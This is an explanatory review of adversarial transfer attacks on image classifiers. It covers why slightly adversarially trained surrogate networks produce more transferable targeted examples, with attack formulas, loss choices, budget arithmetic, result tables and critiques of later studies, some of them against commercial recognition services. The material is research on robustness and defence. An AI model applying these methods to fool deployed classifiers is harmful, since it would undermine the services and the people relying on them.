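# Slightly adversarially trained surrogate models as sources of transferable adversarial examples

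## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. The best-studied cases are photographs given to image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The alteration, or perturbation, is usually too small for a person to notice. The usual method of finding it uses the network's weights, the numbers set in training, to calculate how changing each value in the image affects the output. Companies that run classifiers as a service do not normally release their weights, but attackers can manage without them because adversarial examples transfer, which means that an image that fools one network often fools another with different weights and a different design. An attacker can therefore make the examples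 on their own network, the surrogate model, and use them against a network they cannot inspect, the target model.

Research on transfer long focused on the procedure for finding the perturbation. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, kept an existing procedure and changed the surrogate. They used networks trained with mild adversarial training, a defence in which a network learns from perturbed images. They found that adversarial examples made on these slightly robust networks transferred much better than examples made on ordinary ones. The training perturbations could be more than two hundred times smaller than those in the attack.

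### Attacks and transfer

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any label other than the correct one. A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier gives one particular wrong label, the intended class, which the attacker has chosen beforehand. Let $F$ be the surrogate model, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label, $t$ the intended class and $\delta$ the perturbation. The attacker looks for a $\delta$ that satisfies

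$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le B \quad\text{and}\quad F(x+\delta)\neq y \ \text{(untargeted)} \quad\text{or}\quad F(x+\delta)=t \ \text{(targeted)}.$$

The example transfers if the same condition on the label holds for the target model $G$. The transfer success rate is the share of examples that transfer.

The limit $B$, called the attack budget, applies here to the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and each runs from 0 to 255 in whole steps called grey levels. Most studies rescale these values to lie between 0 and 1, so a budget of 16/255 lets every value rise or fall by up to 16 grey levels. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the two images when each is treated as a point. An L2 limit caps the total change, which the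 attacker may spread over the whole picture or concentrate in a few pixels.

Researchers count successes in different ways. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines an untargeted transfer as one where the surrogate and target models both label the clean image correctly and both mislabel the perturbed one. Springer and colleagues count every image, including those the target model already got wrong, and report the rate on clean images as a baseline. Including those images hardly affects the success rates of targeted attacks on a thousand classes, since a clean image seldom happens to receive the intended label, but it adds the target model's ordinary errors to untargeted rates.

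Three datasets of labelled photographs recur in the experiments. The version of ImageNet that most studies use has 1,000 classes, and its classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels. ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet with ten classes that are easy to tell apart. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, but its images are only 32 by 32 pixels. The smaller datasets make it practical to train many surrogates from several random starts, as Zhang and colleagues did. Results on them may not hold on ImageNet, because targeted transfer is considerably harder with larger images and more classes.

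### How the attacker finds the perturbation

The condition on the label is a yes-or-no matter and gives no direction in which to search. The attacker therefore works with a loss, a number that falls as the surrogate moves towards the intended answer. Most of the attacks in this literature extend the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM). At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each image value, and then moves every value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the helpful direction:

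$$\delta_{i+1}=\operatorname{clip}_B\big(\delta_i-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{\delta} L(x+\delta_i,t)\big).$$

Clipping keeps each change within the budget and each value within the valid range. An untargeted attack instead raises the loss for the correct label.

A perturbation fitted closely to the surrogate may exploit quirks that the target model lacks, and several additions to I-FGSM are meant to prevent this. Momentum adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to the current one, which steadies the search direction. Random input transformations resize, crop or flip the image differently before each gradient computation, so that the perturbation cannot depend on one exact position and scale. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) introduced a third addition, which blurs the gradient to approximate its average over many shifted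 copies of the image.

*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) compared the effects of random transformations, momentum and blurring on targeted attacks on ImageNet-like images. Random transformations alone produced substantial transfer, while momentum or blurring alone made little difference, and combining all three worked best. Springer and colleagues used this combination for 300 steps, with a budget of 16/255, a momentum factor of 0.9 and random resizing by a factor between 3/4 and 4/3.

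The choice of loss also matters. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $z_t$ for each class $t$ and converts these scores into probabilities $p_t$. The usual cross-entropy loss for an intended class $t$ is $-\log p_t$. Its gradient with respect to $z_t$ is $p_t-1$, which shrinks towards zero as the surrogate becomes confident of that class. Zhao and colleagues proposed the logit loss, $-z_t$, whose gradient is always $-1$, so the attack keeps raising the score long after the surrogate predicts the intended class. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a DenseNet-121 target (both common convolutional networks), the targeted success rate with cross-entropy rose from 26.9% after 20 steps to 42.6% after 300, while with the logit loss it rose from 29.3% to 72.5%.

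The vanishing gradient is probably only part of the explanation, since I-FGSM uses the gradient's sign and not its size. The two losses also differ in direction, because cross-entropy pushes down the scores of rival classes and the logit loss does not. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) offers a complementary explanation based on the margin, the lead of the intended class over the others. On 50 adversarial images made on a ResNet-50, the margin under cross-entropy rose rapidly in the first few steps, whereas under the logit loss it kept growing. A large margin plausibly helps the intended class stay ahead when the image is given to another network, where the attack has less effect.

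### Why targeted examples transfer less readily

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), the first large study on ImageNet, showed a clear gap between untargeted and targeted attacks. It took 100 images that five networks all classified correctly and used each network in turn as the surrogate. Between 61% and 95% of the untargeted examples also fooled the other networks, but only 0% to 4% of the targeted examples received the intended label from another network. The perturbations were fairly large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 grey levels per value.

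Part of the reason is that an untargeted example only has to leave the region of images that the target model labels correctly, and on ImageNet any of 999 wrong classes will do, while a targeted example has to reach one particular class. Liu and colleagues illustrated this by plotting the labels that each of five networks gave on a flat slice through image space around one photograph. The boundary of the correct class lay in nearly the same place for all five, so a step that crossed it in one network tended to cross it in the others. Farther out, the labels differed from network to network, and at most 21 of the 1,000 classes appeared on the slice. Liu and colleagues also measured the gradients of different networks over their test images and found them almost at right angles, so the direction towards a given class in one network carries little information about the direction in another.

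Some of the early failure was due to the attacks themselves. Researchers had usually stopped after 20 steps or fewer, which is enough for untargeted examples, but Zhao and colleagues showed that targeted ones need far more. Making the examples on several networks at once also helps. When Liu and colleagues used four networks, between 11% and 46% of the targeted examples succeeded on a fifth network.

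The gap between untargeted and targeted transfer has narrowed but not closed. Zhao and colleagues used the logit loss to make 100 adversarial images on four networks jointly, then sent them to Google's commercial image-recognition service, where 51% succeeded as untargeted attacks and 18% as targeted ones. Targeted success also depends on the chosen class. In another of their tests, it fell from 84% when the target class was the classifier's second guess for the clean image to 53% when it was the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues found a wide gap for ordinary surrogates even on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. With an attack budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-50 as the target model, untargeted examples succeeded 79.9% of the time and targeted ones 39.4%.

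Targeted transfer is a harder test of a surrogate than untargeted transfer because the same perturbation must push two separately trained networks towards the same class. An untargeted attack may succeed just by disrupting the target model.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training was developed to protect classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form of a problem with two nested parts, written here with the L2 limit that most of the work on surrogates uses:

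$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their correct labels. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the training budget.

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. With the weights fixed, the training program uses projected gradient descent to search for the perturbation of each image, within the budget, that raises the loss most. This method takes a step along the gradient and, if the step leaves the permitted region, moves back to the nearest point inside it. For their CIFAR-10 surrogates, Springer and colleagues used seven steps of length $0.3\varepsilon$, enough in total to cross the region.

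In the outer part, the minimisation, the program holds the perturbation fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image, which keeps its correct label. This update works the same way as in ordinary training on a clean image. The program then computes a new perturbation against the updated network. Over many rounds, the network learns to give the correct label throughout a small region around each training image, whereas ordinary training fits only the image itself.

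The inner search is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They found peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height, and conjectured that a network that withstands this search would also withstand other gradient-based attacks.

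If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the inner part leaves the images unchanged and the procedure is ordinary training. Raising this training budget moves the result from an ordinary classifier toward a strongly robust one. Springer and colleagues tested ten settings on ImageNet, from 0 to 5. Adversarial training on ImageNet takes a lot of computation because every adjustment of the weights requires a new attack, so they used ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had already trained and published.

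### The two budgets compared

The training budget limits the perturbations used to train the surrogate, and the attack budget limits the perturbation the attacker may later add to an image. Papers often use $\varepsilon$ for both, but comparing the numbers directly is misleading because a larger number doesn't always mean a larger perturbation. A training budget of 0.1 in the L2 norm limits the perturbation over the whole image, while an attack budget of 16/255 (about 0.063) in the L∞ norm limits the change to each value separately.

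To compare them, the attack has to be expressed in the L2 norm. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours contains 150,528 values. If the attacker changes every one of them by the full 16/255, the L2 norm of the perturbation is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times\tfrac{16}{255}\approx 24.3,$$

or some 243 times a training budget of 0.1. Conversely, a training budget of 0.1 spread evenly over the image comes to about 0.07 of one grey level per value. The table gives the same arithmetic for other training budgets.

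| Training budget (L2) | Even change per value, in grey levels | Largest L2 norm of a 16/255 attack, as a multiple of the training budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 2,434 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 243 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 24 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 5 |

These figures depend on image size. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so the same attack reaches an L2 norm of at most 3.5, and a training budget of 0.1 amounts to almost half a grey level per value. The same budget therefore makes training noticeably stronger on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

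Adversarial examples transfer better from a slightly adversarially trained surrogate, which is surprising given how small the training perturbations are. On ImageNet, an even change of 0.07 of a grey level would be lost if the image were saved in an ordinary file, which stores only whole levels. Training at that budget offers no serious protection against an attack two hundred times larger, and it doesn't change the target model, so one would expect the surrogate to behave much like an ordinary one. If it did differ, one would guess that it would be a worse surrogate, because adversarial training is meant to make a network harder to fool.

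The comparison understates the effect of the training in one respect. The inner search chooses all 150,528 tiny changes so that their effects on the loss add up, whereas the effects of random noise largely cancel. If the loss is roughly linear over such a short distance, a worst-case perturbation raises it by about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) the typical effect of random noise with the same L2 norm.

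## The first experiments with slightly robust surrogates

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon first used slightly robust surrogates in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) to test a theory about which image patterns adversarial perturbations exploit. They argued that an ordinary network relies partly on small, fragile patterns that vary from one network to the next, while an adversarially trained network relies more on patterns that other networks also use. If so, perturbations made on an adversarially trained surrogate should transfer better. They tested this with a fairly simple experiment in a February 2021 preprint, then expanded it into a much larger study presented later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

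### The February 2021 experiment

The team trained ten surrogates on CIFAR-10, one normally and nine adversarially, with perturbation budgets that doubled from 1/256 up to 1. All were ResNets, with 50 layers according to the main text and 56 according to the table of training settings. Adversarial training doubled the training time per network, from about 24 hours to about 48 on the same machine with two GPUs.

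The attack was plain projected gradient descent, without the momentum, random transformations and blurring used in the later study. It ran for 100 steps with an L2 budget of 2, which is 32 times a training budget of 1/16 and equals about 9 grey levels per value if spread evenly over the image. The targets were six ordinary convolutional networks, including VGG16, DenseNet121 and Xception. They were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10, whereas the surrogates were trained only on CIFAR-10.

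Untargeted examples transferred slightly better from surrogates with training budgets up to 1/8 than from the ordinary surrogate. Success peaked near 1/16 and fell at larger budgets. The targeted attack was largely ineffective from the ordinary surrogate, but a training budget of about 1/16 raised its success sharply. Springer and colleagues published these results only as curves. They found a similar pattern on ImageNet-9, using smaller, 20-layer ResNets as surrogates. ImageNet-9 is a set of roughly 200,000 ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

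Some of the targeted gain may reflect a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues later reached 39.4% targeted success on CIFAR-10 with ordinary surrogates, using perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 1.7. The two experiments differ in several ways, including how the target models were trained, but an ordinary surrogate can evidently do better on this dataset than the February curves suggest. The team said they were not trying to build the strongest possible attack.

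Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon also drew a broader conclusion than the curves support. In the abstract, they recommended robust classifiers in general as surrogates, although the untargeted advantage was limited to training budgets of 1/8 or less. They wrote of "slightly robust" networks instead in their next paper, *Uncovering Universal Features*, presented at a 2021 ICML workshop on adversarial machine learning. There they reported that mild adversarial training improved targeted transfer even from convolutional networks to transformers, a different family of image classifiers. The full set of tests is in the NeurIPS study.

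### Design of the NeurIPS experiment

The February experiment used small images and a basic attack. Springer and colleagues then tested whether the effect held on full-sized photographs with a strong attack, using the full ImageNet classification task. Their ResNet-50 surrogates came from a series that Salman, Ilyas and colleagues had released with *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), a study of transfer learning, in which a trained network is reused as the starting point for a new task. The series offered one architecture at many levels of adversarial training, from which the team chose the training budgets 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5.

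They drew 1,000 images at random from ImageNet's validation set, one from each class. They assigned the intended classes at random, using each of the 1,000 classes once and never giving an image its own correct class. Some classifiers may tend to give heavily disturbed images the same few labels, so the attack would appear to work if many images had one of those labels as their intended class. Using each class only once guards against this, because a classifier that gave every image the same label would produce a success rate of only 0.1%.

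Random assignment also makes the test fairly demanding, since a random class out of 1,000 is seldom one that the classifier already considers likely.

For each surrogate, the team made one adversarial example per image with the 300-step attack described above, which used no information from the target models. They tested the same examples on every target model, resizing the images where a model required a different size. The main comparison used an attack budget of 16/255, and the team also plotted results for 8/255, 12/255 and 24/255.

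Eight of the target models were convolutional networks with ordinary training: Xception, VGG16, ResNet50V2, InceptionV3, MobileNetV2, DenseNet121, NASNetLarge and EfficientNetB4. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so its early layers respond only to local patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and can combine information from all of them starting in its first layer. The team tested one standard vision transformer, ViT, and two compact designs, LeViT and CCT.

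The last target model was CLIP, which also processes images with a transformer but was trained to match images with short written descriptions. It was not explicitly trained on ImageNet's labels. To use it as a classifier, one supplies the class names as text, and CLIP picks the name whose encoding is most similar to that of the image. A targeted example that succeeds on CLIP has therefore transferred to a different architecture and a different training task.

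### Ordinary and slightly robust surrogates compared

The table gives targeted transfer success rates, in per cent, with the logit loss and with cross-entropy, for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for one with a training budget of 0.1.

| Target model | Logit loss, budget 0 | Logit loss, budget 0.1 | Gain in points | Cross-entropy, budget 0 | Cross-entropy, budget 0.1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
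| Xception | 45.9 | 77.2 | 31.3 | 10.4 | 54.0 | 43.6 |
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 38.8 | 9.6 | 59.4 | 49.8 |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 49.2 | 4.6 | 45.8 | 41.2 |
| InceptionV3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 50.8 | 40.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.9 | 52.5 | 29.6 | 6.4 | 32.1 | 25.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 6.1 | 40.5 | 78.8 | 38.3 |
| NASNetLarge | 60.3 | 81.6 | 21.3 | 13.1 | 66.0 | 52.9 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 29.3 | 6.8 | 41.1 | 34.3 |
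| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 29.5 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The slightly robust surrogate did better on every target model with both losses. With the logit loss, average success on the eight convolutional networks rose from 43.2% to 72.6%. These gains are much too large to come from the choice of images. With 1,000 images per surrogate, the sampling error in the difference between two rates is about two percentage points, and the smallest gain among the convolutional networks was 6.1 points.

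Changing the surrogate helped more than changing the loss. Replacing cross-entropy with the logit loss had been one of the largest recent improvements in targeted attacks, and with the ordinary surrogate it raised the average success rate on convolutional targets from 12.8% to 43.2%. Keeping cross-entropy and switching to the slightly robust surrogate raised it to 53.5%. Cross-entropy with the slightly robust surrogate did at least as well as the logit loss with the ordinary one on all ten target models, although the difference was under two percentage points on DenseNet121 and EfficientNetB4.

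The result was similar with a third loss, which combines a measure of distance from the intended class with a term that pushes the image away from its correct class. The convolutional average rose from 23.2% to 57.7%.

Attacks on the transformers needed both changes. On ViT, cross-entropy with an ordinary surrogate achieved 0.8%. The logit loss alone added 3.1 points, the slightly robust surrogate alone added 7.8, and the two together added 32.6. CLIP showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Perhaps little of the perturbation's effect carries over to such different networks, so an example succeeds only if the perturbation uses patterns that the target model responds to and, with the help of the logit loss, makes them strong enough.

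According to Springer and colleagues, nobody had tested targeted transfer against transformers before. Shao and colleagues had found in 2021 that transformers resist transferred attacks better than convolutional networks, especially when the surrogate is convolutional. The ordinary surrogate's low success rates are consistent with that finding. The slightly robust surrogate's examples succeeded on CLIP only about 11% of the time, but that surrogate was a convolutional network trained on labels, and the rate for its ordinary counterpart was 0.4%.

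Similarity of design did not predict transfer well. ResNet50V2 is a revised version of the surrogate's architecture, yet with the ordinary surrogate and the logit loss it was the hardest of the eight convolutional networks to attack. Transfer to it also improved the most when the slightly robust surrogate replaced the ordinary one. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of ResNet50V2's design from that of its training, since the target models' weights came from a different collection than the surrogate's.

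The team also compared their results with those of the feature distribution attack, an earlier method that perturbs a network's internal activations. Its success rates were 43.5% on VGG16, 22.9% on MobileNetV2 and 57.9% on DenseNet121, all well below the slightly robust surrogate's results with the logit loss. This comparison is weaker than the others because the team copied the rates from the attack's original paper. Running the attack on ImageNet would have required thousands of additional trained models, since the method needs them for every target class.

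### Why DenseNet121 gained so little

DenseNet121 stands out in the table, with a gain of only 6.1 points under the logit loss. The ordinary surrogate already succeeded on it 77.9% of the time with that loss, so at most 22.1 points were left to gain. With cross-entropy, the ordinary surrogate succeeded only 40.5% of the time, and the slightly robust one added 38.3 points. Across all three losses, success rates on DenseNet121 ranged from 40.5% to 77.9% with the ordinary surrogate and from 78.4% to 84.0% with the slightly robust one, so a strong attack on the ordinary surrogate had already achieved most of what the slightly robust one could offer.

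Limited room for improvement doesn't fully explain why the gains differed between target models. The slightly robust surrogate cut the number of failures by more than half on NASNetLarge, where the ordinary surrogate succeeded 60.3% of the time, but by only slightly more than a quarter on DenseNet121.

Springer and colleagues suggested that an ordinary ResNet-50 and DenseNet121 respond to many of the same patterns, and they cited a separate experiment on internal activations as support. On this account, mild adversarial training helps by steering the attack away from patterns that only the surrogate uses. It therefore helps little when the target model shares most of the surrogate's patterns.

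A low starting success rate did not guarantee a large gain. The rate against CLIP started near zero and rose by 10.8 points, a smaller gain than for any other target model except DenseNet121. The largest gains came on convolutional networks such as ResNet50V2 and VGG16, where the ordinary surrogate had done poorly or moderately well but a better one could reach a high rate.

### Untargeted results

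The NeurIPS study offers less evidence on untargeted attacks. The team reported that a small training budget improved untargeted success on every convolutional target model, but gave these results only as curves. On ImageNet, they reused the 1,000 targeted examples from each surrogate and counted any wrong label as a success, rather than running a separate untargeted attack.

The intended class is always a wrong class, so every targeted success is also an untargeted one. The table therefore implies that, with a training budget of 0.1 and the logit loss, the untargeted rate was at least 64.5% on ResNet50V2 and 84.0% on DenseNet121.

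These rates measure a side effect of the targeted attack. An untargeted attack would lower the score of the correct class and let the image move towards whichever wrong class was easiest to reach. It might depend less on the surrogate, because Liu and colleagues had found that the boundary around the correct class tends to lie in a similar place in different networks. The February experiment did use examples made for an untargeted attack, and its gain was slight. Together the two studies give good evidence that slightly robust surrogates help targeted attacks, but weaker evidence about how much they help untargeted ones.

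### Limits of the evidence

All the ImageNet surrogates were ResNet-50s, and the February study used smaller ResNets, so neither study can rule out that the effect depends on something particular to ResNets. To limit computation, the team did not generate examples using several slightly robust surrogates at once, although they expected that to raise success further.

The NeurIPS study reports no repeated training runs. Networks with the same architecture and training budget still differ, because training starts from random weights and presents the images in a random order, and some may happen to be better surrogates than others. A single network at each training budget cannot show how large this variation is. However, several slightly robust networks with neighbouring training budgets also did better than the ordinary one, which makes it somewhat less likely that the improvement was due to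 chance.

All those comparisons still use the same ordinary network as their baseline, and if it were an unusually poor surrogate, every slightly robust one would look good beside it. That seems unlikely, at least for DenseNet121, because Zhao and colleagues had obtained 72.5% on a DenseNet-121 using an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same loss and number of steps, close to the ordinary network's 77.9% here.

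The team identified 0.1 as the best training budget for convolutional networks from the same tests that supply the success rates. Choosing the best of several settings after seeing the results tends to overstate how well that setting works. The bias is probably small compared with gains of 20 to 50 points, and the best budget was about the same for all eight convolutional networks. But it was higher for the transformers, so an attacker who knew nothing about the target model would have to choose a compromise budget.

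The team's untargeted results include images that the target model already misclassified, which can make the differences between surrogates look smaller than they are. If a target model mislabels a quarter of the clean images, and most of those stay wrong after the attack, the choice of surrogate can affect the outcome mainly for the other three quarters. The baseline error rate on clean images doesn't show how many correctly classified images became misclassified with each surrogate.

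## Independent tests, including those that found no benefit

Two studies by other groups appear to contradict the results above. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on commercial image-recognition services and found no strong link between transfer and adversarial training of the surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) compared defended surrogates of very different robustness and found that robustness hardly mattered. Neither study aimed to test slightly robust surrogates, so what the results imply about them depends on the training budgets used and the models attacked.

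### Commercial image-recognition services

Mao and colleagues tested whether laboratory findings hold when the attacker knows nothing about the target model's design or training data. They attacked services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. The tasks were recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and classifying faces as male or female, though Google's service did not offer the second. For each task, the team perturbed 200 photographs using 180 combinations of surrogate and attack.

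The surrogates in the main analysis were ResNets with 18, 34 or 50 layers. Half started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and half from random weights. The team trained each kind in three ways: on the original images, on images with random flips, rotations and colour changes, and adversarially. Testing the resulting 18 surrogates with nine attacks on four services gave 648 success rates for the object task.

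Counting successes was harder than in the laboratory because each service returns several labels at once and uses its own vocabulary. The team matched each service's labels to the ten classes by hand and counted a misclassification when none of the labels returned with enough confidence matched the correct class.

They then fitted linear regressions, which estimate how much each factor changes the success rate on average. In the object task, adversarial training raised the misclassification rate by 1.0 percentage point, but this estimate met only the loosest of the team's three significance levels (p < 0.1). In the gender task, it lowered the success rate by 2.1 points on images of women and 1.6 points on images of men. These losses are substantial relative to the average success rates, which were only about 6% and 7%.

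Mao and colleagues wrote that adversarial training showed no strong correlation with transfer. This fits their results on the object task better than those on the gender task, where adversarial training reduced transfer by a statistically significant amount (p < 0.01). The effect also varied with the surrogate's depth. On images of women, adversarial training reduced transfer from a ResNet-18 that started from random weights by 3.3 points but made almost no difference for a ResNet-50. They found many such inconsistencies and concluded that training a good surrogate "needs trial and error".

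### Reasons the effect could have gone unseen

Zhang and colleagues listed this conclusion among those that conflict with their own experiments. They trained three surrogates at each training budget on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, and found that small budgets helped transfer while large ones hindered it. Mao and colleagues treated adversarial training as a yes-or-no factor, so their test could not reveal an effect that reverses as the budget grows.

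The reply is plausible but unproven, because Mao and colleagues do not state their training budget. A large budget would explain the losses in the gender task. The weak result in the object task could mean the budget was near the point where the benefit turns into harm, but several features of the design could also explain it.

One possible explanation is that, for the object task, the team adjusted only the last layer of the pretrained surrogates and froze the rest. Adversarial training could then change how the network combined features into class scores, but not how it extracted those features from the image. This can't be the whole explanation, since the surrogates that started from random weights showed no clear effect either. But the team trained those networks on only about 4,000 photographs, compared with 1.28 million in the full ImageNet training set.

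The results were also averaged over nine attacks, some of which look for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate. These perturbations transferred poorly, so a better surrogate could make little difference. In the object task, the choice of service alone accounted for 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates. Adding all the differences in surrogate training to the regression raised this only to 65.6%, while adding the attack method as well raised it to 89.9%. The study was much better suited to finding which services and attacks mattered most than to finding the best training budget for a surrogate.

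### Surrogates from a public collection of defences

Fenaux and colleagues asked whether a company should reveal that it has defended its classifier. They gathered 181 models and ran nine untargeted attacks. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks them by how often they classify images correctly under strong attack. For each dataset, the team used the least robust, median and most robust defended models as surrogates, alongside several ordinary ones. The attack budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of images that the target models misclassified, averaged over the nine attacks.

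| Target models | No attack | Ordinary surrogates | Least robust defended surrogate | Median defended surrogate | Most robust defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 6.0 | 77.4 | 20.7 | 26.8 | 28.2 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3 | 14.8 | 19.4 | 21.3 | 20.6 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 24.2 | 57.4 | 29.6 | 32.4 | 32.0 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 32.6 | 32.7 |

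The defended surrogates did far worse than the ordinary ones against ordinary target models. Part of the gap may be due to the choice of ordinary surrogates, since the team used, where it could, the networks that each attack's inventors had specified. But a gap of almost 50 points on CIFAR-10 is hard to explain that way. It is also consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that large training budgets hinder transfer.

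Against defended target models, the defended surrogates did better than the ordinary ones, although the differences were much smaller. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary surrogates raised the error rate by only 2.5 points over its level without an attack, while the median defended surrogate raised it by 9.0. An attacker therefore does better with a surrogate that matches the target, defended or not, so Fenaux and colleagues concluded that keeping a defence secret can have some value.

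The LGV attack was an exception. It first trains the surrogate further, in large steps, and then uses the networks produced along the way. With LGV, the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate caused ordinary target models to misclassify 95.5% of images, close to the 98.4% that LGV achieved with ordinary surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training, which includes no defence, makes the surrogate less robust. If they are right, the poor results with the other attacks come from the robustness itself rather than another property of the defended networks.

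### The test across ten levels of robustness

The part of the study that seems most relevant to training budgets used defended models as both surrogates and targets. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, divided the list into ten equal groups and drew one model at random from each. They used each of the ten as a surrogate against all the other defended models. For each of the nine attacks, they calculated the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its success. The coefficients lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the team concluded that a surrogate's robustness was not a significant factor in transfer.

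Ten surrogates are too few to establish that. A correlation across ten points must exceed about 0.63 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. The models also came from a collection that spans many research papers and several kinds of defence, and these differences may have hidden an effect of robustness.

More importantly, probably none of the ten was slightly robust. Fenaux and colleagues do not name the models or give their training budgets, so this is an inference from the models' source, RobustBench. RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 models against changes of up to 8/255 per value, and developers who want a high rank have good reason to train for perturbations of about that size. Such a perturbation can have an L2 norm of up to 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image, some 28 times the training budget of 1/16 that worked best in the February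 2021 experiment by Springer and colleagues. The defended CIFAR-10 models also showed the drop in accuracy that usually comes with strong adversarial training. They classified 87.7% of clean images correctly on average, against 94.0% for the ordinary models.

A model near the bottom of this ranking is a weak defence, but it is not necessarily slightly robust in the sense used here, because its developers may have trained it at the full budget with a less effective method.

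The ten surrogates were tested only against defended models, but Springer and colleagues had claimed an advantage against ordinary ones. Even a slightly robust surrogate in the sample would therefore not have shown whether they were right. Such a surrogate might do well against an ordinary network and poorly against a strongly robust one, as the ordinary surrogates did in the main comparison.

An earlier study by Miller and Vosoughi, *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020), has much the same limitation. They found that attacks from ordinary surrogates transferred better when they stopped training early, but this advantage disappeared when they attacked one robust, adversarially trained ResNet-18 from another on CIFAR-10. Their training budget was 0.05 in the L∞ norm, almost 13 grey levels per value. This allows an L2 norm of up to 2.8, about 44 times the best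 budget in the February experiment. Early stopping gave some benefit in networks whose adversarial training had failed to protect them against iterative attacks, but Miller and Vosoughi did not vary the budget to find how much robustness removes the benefit.

### How the choice of budgets limits what a study can find

Let $T(\varepsilon)$ be the transfer success rate of a surrogate with training budget $\varepsilon$, so that $T(0)$ is the rate for an ordinary surrogate. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, $T$ rises above $T(0)$ at small budgets, passes a peak and drops below $T(0)$ at large ones. A study that compares an ordinary surrogate with adversarially trained ones at a single budget $\varepsilon_1$ estimates only

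$$\Delta = T(\varepsilon_1)-T(0).$$

The same curve gives a positive $\Delta$ if $\varepsilon_1$ is small, a negative one if it is large, and a value near zero if it lies where the curve crosses its starting level. Three teams that each tested a single budget could therefore report three different conclusions without any of them having made a mistake.

More surrogates help only if some of them have small budgets. Testing ten strongly robust models shows how $T$ behaves only far beyond the peak, where it may be almost flat, and misses the rise before the peak. Even with small budgets included, a linear correlation can hide the pattern, because the rise and fall in success can cancel and leave a coefficient close to zero. Plotting the success rate at each budget avoids this.

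The claim can be tested fairly, even though someone could dismiss any negative result by saying that the budget was wrong. A fair test would involve training surrogates of the same architecture on the same data, with a budget of zero and several small budgets, and trying their adversarial examples on ordinary target models. If none of the small budgets beat ordinary training, that would count against the finding. Fenaux and colleagues used much larger perturbations, as did Miller and Vosoughi, and the budget that Mao and colleagues used is unknown, so their results neither refute nor replicate the finding.

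### Benchmarks of transfer attacks

Large benchmarks usually aim to rank attacks under identical conditions, so it makes sense to keep the surrogate fixed, though they could include slightly robust surrogates with little extra work. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, collected more than a hundred attacks and, unless they state otherwise, made the examples on an ordinary ResNet-50. Their adversarially trained network is a target, one of five defences they attacked.

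The results on that network resemble those of Fenaux and colleagues. An attack called GRA caused an ordinary Inception-v3 to misclassify 81.9% of images, compared with 17.7% for plain I-FGSM. On the adversarially trained network, GRA reached 49.7% and I-FGSM 39.7%. GRA's success rate was therefore more than four times that of I-FGSM on the ordinary network but only modestly higher on the defended one, at least with an ordinary surrogate.

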